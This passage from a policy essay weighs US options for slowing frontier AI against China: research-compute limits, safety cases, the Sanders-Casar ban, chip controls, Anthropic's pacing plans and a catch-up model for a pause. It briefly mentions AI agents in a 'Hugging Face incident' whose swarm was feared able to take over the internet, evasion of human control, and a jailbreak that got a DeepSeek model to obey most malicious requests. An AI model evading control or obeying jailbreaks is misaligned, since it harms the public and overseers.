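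The effects of regulating at home also depend on whether releases or research slow down. *America First* observes that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research much. That would preserve the American lead and give Chinese companies less to distil, but it would not reduce the danger of losing control of a model inside the laboratory. A rule that shifts compute from research to customers has roughly the opposite effect, because it slows research while companies keep selling their best models, which others can keep copying.

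### Rules that Washington could adopt

The simplest rule limits the share of its compute that a company may use for research and training. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier companies now use about half of their compute this way. He would allow 20 percent and have them use the other 80 percent to serve customers. Inspectors would only need a rough idea of what each data centre was doing, so a government with little expertise could enforce the limit almost immediately. He also expects the limit to make AI slightly cheaper for customers.

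He guesses that progress would slow by 25 to 50 percent, which fits his rule of thumb relating compute to research speed. Cutting research's share of compute from 50 to 20 percent would divide research compute by 2.5 and slow research to about 65 percent of its former speed. The 5 percent limit in his group's stricter August version would slow it to about a third.

The rule limits only the share of compute that goes to research, so a company that built two and a half times as many data centres would have as much compute for research as before. Research and customer use are also hard to tell apart, because AI that does research works largely by inference, just as a customer's chatbot does. Auditors would have to know who was using a model and for what.

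A safety-case rule requires the developer to show, through a structured argument backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, endorses a version for AI by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Under Aguirre's proposal, narrow tools and systems well below the frontier could go ahead. Developers could build more general and autonomous systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

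A compute limit slows safe and dangerous projects alike, whereas requiring a safety case would let the safe ones proceed. But nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a system that is smarter than its assessors. If no developer could pass, the United States would end up in a unilateral pause that Congress had not voted for. Assessors would also need an institution to work in. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI.

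IFP's version of "pacing" would not restrict anything yet. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The aim is to prevent weekly or daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

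Conditional rules can attract people who disagree about the future, because someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development does not expect the restrictions ever to apply. But the thresholds are hard to set in time, and IFP proposes no numbers. IFP noted that in August 2026 independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Congress may have less time to write the condition than IFP's patient approach suggests.

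IFP doesn't want rules that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. It therefore recommends extending the American lead through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, which would put pressure on Beijing. At the same time, it recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

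The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a lower bar than outperforming the best experts at everything. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

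After the pause, developers would submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' main reason for acting now concerns the companies more than China. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and accuses them of racing ahead instead.

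The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The new department would have to work with the State Department on these agreements. But the sponsors' summary does not tie the American pause to anything China does. The pause would end when the department's rules are ready, and the ban would be permanent.

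Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't address the concern of people who accept regulation and worry that China will keep going. Sanders urged Trump to work on limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

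Critics think the bill would do more than pause new training. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason notes that the sponsors have said today's models can already automate such research. If so, American companies would have to withdraw products while Chinese companies kept theirs, a far larger concession than stopping new training. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. Marcus could accept a pause of several years but opposes a permanent unilateral ban as "a guarantee of leaving the US behind".

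In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill has not passed, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar says his priority for the new Congress is a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks this bill might attract some Republicans. Its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once but does not define.

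Regulating at home doesn't require Xi's agreement, but until at least 2029 even a narrow bill would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### From an invitation to a threat

Once the United States had its own rules, it could approach China in several ways. The mildest is an open invitation to match them, close to what Kokotajlo proposes. China would face no penalty for declining, so the American rules would have to be worth having even if no other country followed. Such an offer would give China little reason to suspect a trap, but it also wouldn't press China to act quickly.

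In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would regulate AI, whatever the other does, because it considers AI a danger to its own security. The two would share information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Some of what they share would also help the other side build more capable models, so Sheehan favours methods that add far more safety than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

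China would have regulatory experience to contribute. Over four years it has introduced what Sheehan calls the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. But much of this regulation began as a way to control online information, which is very different from limiting frontier training.

Talks would also give each government some idea of what the other is doing. Sheehan expects both to assume the worst without that. American officials could not simply trust Chinese assurances, but over many meetings they could often tell whether their counterparts had thought hard about a risk. He would walk away if China offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession would improve safety.

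Under this approach, each country adopts only the rules it wants anyway. Neither has to concede anything, so the approach is easy to start, but this also limits what it can achieve. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the United States still preferred racing to stopping alone when it saw a 30 percent risk of losing control. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that parallel safety may not be enough.

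Congress could restrain American AI development under a law that lapses unless China reciprocates by a set date. It put a similar condition in a 1992 law that barred American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country carried one out. That condition was easy to check because seismometers can detect most underground explosions. Nobody has an equally good detector for training runs, so an AI law would probably rely on the president to certify whether China was complying. A president who disliked the law could use that power to end it.

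The condition could win support from people who reject unilateral limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said much the same about slowing down. Sanders quoted both in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

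But a deadline may encourage Beijing to delay, because American companies would be holding back in the meantime and Chinese companies would not. Beijing could negotiate until the last month and then refuse. If Kokotajlo's guess of a 25 to 50 percent slowdown is right, the United States would lose three to six months of progress for each year it waited, offset by whatever China lost from having less to copy. Extending the deadline would add to the loss. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, invited the United States to join him and extended the moratorium several times. Ronald Reagan never joined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Washington could limit this risk by starting with a loose rule and tightening it each time China matched the previous step.

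Trade penalties give China a reason to match US rules sooner. Sanders's earlier bill, from March 2026, would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The required laws cover government review of AI products before release, as well as workers' share of the profits, union jobs, and a local right to reject data centres. Few American allies would qualify, let alone China. A country would only need to have the laws, so a government could qualify by passing them and then not enforce them.

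Penalties would also change how Chinese officials see American regulation. Rules that apply only to American companies are a domestic matter, but if they came with a chip ban, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that safety was a pretext for keeping China behind. Kokotajlo thinks the existing chip controls have probably made cooperation less likely. The controls also leave the US with less to threaten, since China already can't legally buy many of the best chips.

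The harshest demand that China match US rules would come with a threat of sabotage or military force. Such a threat is more dangerous if the United States has already slowed its own AI development, because it then has more to fear from China continuing and so more reason to carry out the threat.

### What Washington gives up by going first

A negotiator who makes a concession before the talks has less to trade during them. Kokotajlo's own account of Chinese motives strengthens the objection. He expects Beijing to become interested in a deal either because it fears losing control of AI or because it realises it won't catch up. If American companies slowed down, Beijing might take longer to conclude that it won't catch up, or never conclude it.

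A partial limit still leaves a country plenty to bargain with, which partly answers the objection. If its companies use 20 percent of their compute for research, it can offer to go to zero or threaten to return to 50 percent. And if the rule would make the United States safer whatever China does, adopting it isn't much of a sacrifice. This second reply works only for people who already think the danger is serious, and the people making the objection don't.

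Alexander replies that safety rules cost too little to affect the race. He wrote in 2025, when the main proposals required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that such laws would add about 1 percent to the cost of training, and the next round perhaps another 1 percent. If American companies could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times as large under both rounds. This argument is convincing for transparency laws but not for the stronger rules, because cutting the research share from 50 to 20 percent would reduce that tenfold advantage to fourfold if Chinese companies changed nothing.

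Congress can also repeal domestic rules, and a hostile president can withhold resources from the agency that enforces them. Beijing would be right to discount a promise of this kind, although an agreement between governments isn't necessarily more durable. Repealing a statute normally takes both houses of Congress and the president, whereas Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on his own. China's government could drop its matching rules without a public vote.

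If Washington can easily repeal its limits, China has a reason to offer something to keep them in place, but less reason to believe they will last. Making the limits harder to repeal would reassure Beijing but weaken Washington's threat to speed up AI development again.

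## The case against both: stay ahead of China

President Trump rejects both a pause and binding limits at home because he thinks either would waste an American lead. The case for his position rests on four premises: the lead is real; Washington can keep it by controlling chips and stopping rivals from copying American models; a lead gives the United States time to make AI safe later; and an AI frontier led by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than the risks of moving fast. If all four are true, a pause would give up the lead in exchange for a promise that nobody can yet check properly, and a domestic limit would give it up with nothing in return.

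### The policy in Washington

Soon after returning to office, Trump rescinded a Biden order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later, his AI Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" and called for removing barriers to innovation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes two officials on the danger of slowing down. Vice President JD Vance warned that a country that paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

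On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Hassabis backed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Trump kept his policy and replied the next day that the United States must outpace China. He said guardrails were possible but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". On the day of his summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. But Xi urged safeguards at the meeting, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

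Two days later Trump said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for refusing to work with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." According to the White House, the two governments did agree to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

The administration accepts some safeguards. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super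 Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Doing so would move Trump some way towards domestic regulation, though not necessarily towards limits on the speed of AI development.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic makes the fullest argument for staying ahead, though it wants more regulation than Trump does. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two versions of the year 2028, by which time the company expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

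In the first scenario, Washington has tightened chip controls, stopped Chinese companies from copying American models and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules. They also have more to offer or withhold when they want Beijing's cooperation on safety. In the second scenario, Washington fails to close the gaps in its controls or sells China more chips. Chinese models trail by only a few months, but Chinese industry and the Chinese army adopt them faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world.

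Anthropic's best evidence that a lead of a few months matters is Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. Anthropic released it to selected partners first, in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used that lead to break into American infrastructure.

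The case against an authoritarian lead includes repression as well as espionage. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and some of those people refuse. AI could do the work without them. Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's restrictions, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models. But these figures are about misuse. They give little idea of which country is more likely to lose control of its AI, and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident involved an American system.

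Both scenarios also support the policies Anthropic recommends. Neither includes a case where America keeps a large lead and then loses control of its own AI, or where China catches up despite tight controls. The AI Futures Project's test for scenarios would be hardest for the first one to pass, because in it Beijing watches the gap grow to two years and does nothing drastic.

### How the chip controls work

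Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate hearing that chips and the tools for making them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell China AI chips above a set performance level. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A second set of controls covers the tools, to stop China from making such chips itself. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese companies also struggle to make the fast memory that AI chips need.

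Trump has loosened the controls on chip exports to China. In 2025 he let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had weakened to satisfy earlier limits. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that security experts and former officials from his first administration called this "a strategic misstep". In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Licensed sales were apparently still possible in September, since Amodei was then asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China.

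Amodei also asked for action against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In one smuggling case, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Remote access is simpler because US export law covers selling chips but not renting them out. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on banned chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not followed by May.

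Trump's willingness to bargain over the controls weakens them further. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that allies have less reason to enforce restrictions that Washington may trade away, and companies have more reason to keep their Chinese customers in the hope that the restrictions will end.

### Whether the controls have widened the gap

Export controls have probably widened the gap in compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans that found Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Executives at Chinese AI companies say the shortage of chips holds them back, though they have a reason to say so if they want to buy more. Chinese officials who want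 the controls lifted also have a reason to call the controls futile.

In time, more compute should produce better models. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, an 11-fold advantage would mean Chinese researchers work at about a third of the American pace. A six-month lead would then grow by roughly eight months a year and reach 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range, after a year and a half. This assumes that Chinese companies copy nothing. Anthropic has accused three of them of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

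The evidence on the gap between models is therefore much weaker. In May Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful". *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July the company was saying Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Both statements can be true if the controls slow China and distillation makes up the difference. Nobody can observe how well Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted.

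Chinese labs may also have learned to use compute more efficiently because of the shortage. Anthropic replies that finding efficient methods takes experiments, which themselves require compute. This is plausible, but Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out.

### Anthropic's turn towards pacing

Anthropic never opposed regulation, and one of its arguments for a lead over China was that governments in a close race would be reluctant to regulate. Since September, its chief executive has also wanted AI development to slow down.

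Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for pacing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which many AI agents worked together. It made him fear that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that democratic governments and companies coordinate limits on the speed of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

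Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turns this into an outline for legislation. It includes a speed limit that would make a company wait after training a frontier model before using it to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

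Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In December, however, Betz reported that Amodei would support a pause if it was verifiable and included China (*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). His position is now closer to domestic-first regulation, with pressure on Beijing, than to Trump's. People who still reject both options see this as a mistake. Leavy, for example, thinks Trump's instinct about winning is right (*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026).

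### Is there a race to win?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no end point like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. The leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise the knowledge spreads. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later, because competitors could see from o1 that the approach worked.

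Anthropic agrees that the contest is ongoing and has no finish line. Its argument requires only that a lead of some months be useful, as it was with Mythos. Arbel and Tokson also concede that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories, capital and experience that nobody can download. This supports the case for export controls, which try to make the lead in AI depend on the same things.

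The two professors wrote in May that self-improvement was unlikely to make a lead grow without limit, because returns usually diminish. Their argument is less reassuring given the acceleration Amodei described in September, although a follower could start the same process a few months later.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in models would let China dominate anyone, because factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Anthropic answers the first point by arguing that an army could put a new capability into use within weeks and that AI would speed up research on other weapons and technologies, but it has no comparable answer to the question about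 control.

### Danger on both sides

Racing also makes accidents more likely in both countries. If each had a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that harmed everyone, and the chances were independent, the combined risk would be 19 percent. If looser rules doubled each country's risk, the combined risk would be 36 percent. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan, arguing that a group of friendly governments can't keep out a biological weapon or an uncontrolled AI from outside the group.

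Anthropic replies that companies cut corners when their rivals are close, so a wide lead over China would make American companies safer. But American companies also race one another. Amodei wrote in November that they "are rarely more than a few months apart". A two-year lead over China would not ease the pressure on OpenAI if Google and Anthropic were two months behind it. American companies could use the lead only if an agreement or a law slowed them all together, and Trump's version of the argument rejects a binding law.

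Trump instead replies that the predicted disasters "won't happen". If he is right, nobody needs the lead to buy time for safety. His policy therefore depends on that judgement rather than on Anthropic's argument.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

With the invented numbers from the case for a pause, a lead beats a pause only if the leader uses it to improve safety. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of finishing first and a 30 percent risk of losing control, its expected payoff from racing is about −22. Raising its chance of finishing first to 95 percent improves the payoff only to about −17. If it also used its lead to cut the risk of losing control to 10 percent, the payoff would rise to about +6, better than the 0 it gets if both countries hold back.

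There are good reasons to doubt that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. Trump has said he wants to keep the lead, and every month spent on safety shortens it. A government that considers a Chinese lead a grave danger can always find a reason to delay that work. Companies face the same temptation. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's pace had doubled, by METR's estimate, despite Amodei's appeals for a slowdown.

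Supporters can point to Anthropic's six-week delay. The AI Futures Project thinks America leads China by four to eight months, so the delay equals between a sixth and a third of that lead, a real sacrifice for one company. But the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted is much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone, which suggests that a company will give up little while its competitors keep going.

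Analysts also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of 12 to 24 months would roughly cover that, if Washington made every American company use nearly all of it for this. MIRI expects to need decades, longer than any plausible lead.

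## How long can the United States hold back alone?

A country that pauses frontier AI training alone has to resume before its rival catches up, or accept falling behind. The time the United States would have depends on how far behind Chinese models are and how fast Chinese companies would improve without new American models to learn from. Researchers can measure the gap, but they can only estimate the speed of improvement because the American companies have never all paused at once.

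### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier on this index by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Most measurements from 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind leading American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about level overall with an OpenAI model from six months earlier. At hacking, it matched an Anthropic model from four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks. In AISI's 2025 tests,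 the best models that anyone could download were 6 to 10 months behind.

Other comparisons suggest the gap has almost closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". It also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at about 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

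A percentage gap in test scores doesn't show how many months one side leads by, and it shrinks as both sides approach full marks. It can therefore mislead, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. Developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, and a post on the blog gleech suggests that Chinese models may do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

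The strongest evidence that China has caught up is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But even on the 35 tests whose results Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together and found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

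Estimates of the gap still vary widely. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, puts it at two to three months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months looks reasonable for released models, but the true lead is longer if American companies have better models that they haven't released. None of these tests directly measures how well a model can automate AI research, the ability that would matter most in a takeoff.

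### How much China borrows

Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Chinese companies trail by only months with so much less compute, their researchers are either unusually efficient or getting a lot of help.

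Some of the help comes from what American companies publish or reveal. Companies that followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models sometimes used several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a company that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy a complete training method.

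Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably helps more. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 percent on a hard mathematics test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 73 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent.

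Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given capability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. Distillation also can't replace the trial-and-error training behind the best reasoning models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. This is plausible, since a copy would learn least about subjects the original refuses to discuss, but the evidence is weak because a company that did its own research and neglected hacking would get the same results.

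Open weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a trained model, now seem a less important source of American help to Chinese developers. OpenAI's open model from August 2025 scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index, while one that Alibaba released in July scored about 145. Chinese developers therefore had little to gain from downloading the American model.

Theft could matter more than all of these. AI Futures Project researchers say that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government. If Chinese agents stole a finished model, the United States would immediately lose its lead in models, although China would still need enough chips to run the stolen one. Racing with poor security might therefore gain the United States little, while slowing down and improving security first could leave it with a larger lead once AI surpasses human experts.

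China's own research is harder to assess. DeepSeek has invented training methods that save compute. But the design behind nearly all language models came from Google, and the first reasoning model came from OpenAI. Chinese researchers also have trouble using the compute they have. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often run on different software, so developers lose time adapting models to each one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

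All this suggests that China borrows a great deal, but it doesn't show what fraction of Chinese progress would stop if American progress did.

### From a lead to a catch-up time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) proposes calculating the effect of a halt by splitting the follower's progress into two parts. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion, or copying from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

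Call the gap in capability G, the follower's own research speed a, and the share that diffusion closes each month δ. After the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG. If it starts at G₀, then after t months it is

(G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

This reaches zero after T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the halt begins.

If the follower was keeping pace until then, its speed was a + δG₀, so its raw lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. This ratio is one for a follower that copies nothing, so it catches up in as many months as it is behind. The ratio rises the more a follower relies on copying, because it has less left to copy as it approaches the leader.

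Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates, a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about 12. The ratio is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion supplies u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress at the start, or about 80 percent. With these numbers, the gap closes as follows:

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Closing per month through own research | Closing per month through diffusion |
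|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 59% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 31% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 12% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |

*All percentages are shares of the original gap.*

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan inferred the 80 percent from estimates of the catch-up time and the lead, rather than measuring how much China copies, and the result is sensitive to both. If the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion has to supply 94 percent of Chinese progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

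The formula also works in the other direction. Anyone with a view about the lead and about copying can calculate how long a halt could last:

| Share of Chinese progress from diffusion | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 14 months | 18 months |

The three estimates of the US lead over China are the top of Zhang's range, Epoch AI's average and Ahmed's upper figure. The United States could pause for at most 15 months in all cases but one, and for only six months if Zhang is right.

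The 12-month estimate may also be too long. The full version of Gan's model, in which AI speeds up research, implies that China's own research runs at 13 percent of the American pace at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a 13 percent pace corresponds to 1.7 percent of American compute. Epoch AI's spending figures and the 11-fold advantage that Anthropic cites suggest that China has closer to a tenth of American compute, which under the same assumption would put its research at about 32 percent of the American pace. When Gan raises the pace to 27 percent, catch-up time falls to 9.1 months, and at 42 percent it falls to 7.6. Eight or nine months might therefore be a better estimate than 12, unless Chinese companies use their chips much less efficiently than American companies.

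### Slowing down instead of stopping

Few domestic proposals would stop frontier training completely, and a leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower never overtakes the leader if the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, this minimum speed is about a fifth of the leader's former speed.

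Slowing American AI development would use up some of the lead that the United States would need for a complete halt later. Suppose a compute limit cuts American progress to a third of its former speed, roughly the effect of the AI Futures Project's 5 percent limit under Kokotajlo's rule of thumb. The gap in capability would shrink to about a sixth of its original size and stay there. China would not catch up during the slowdown, but if the United States then halted completely, its lead would last less than four months instead of 12.

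The AI Futures Project's team is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the point of "Automated Coder", when AI fully automates software engineering. Members' median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some would start now, while others think starting early would do little or no good. An early slowdown sets a precedent and gives regulators practice, but it may use up part of the US lead before the most dangerous period.

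### What a pause buys in Gan's model

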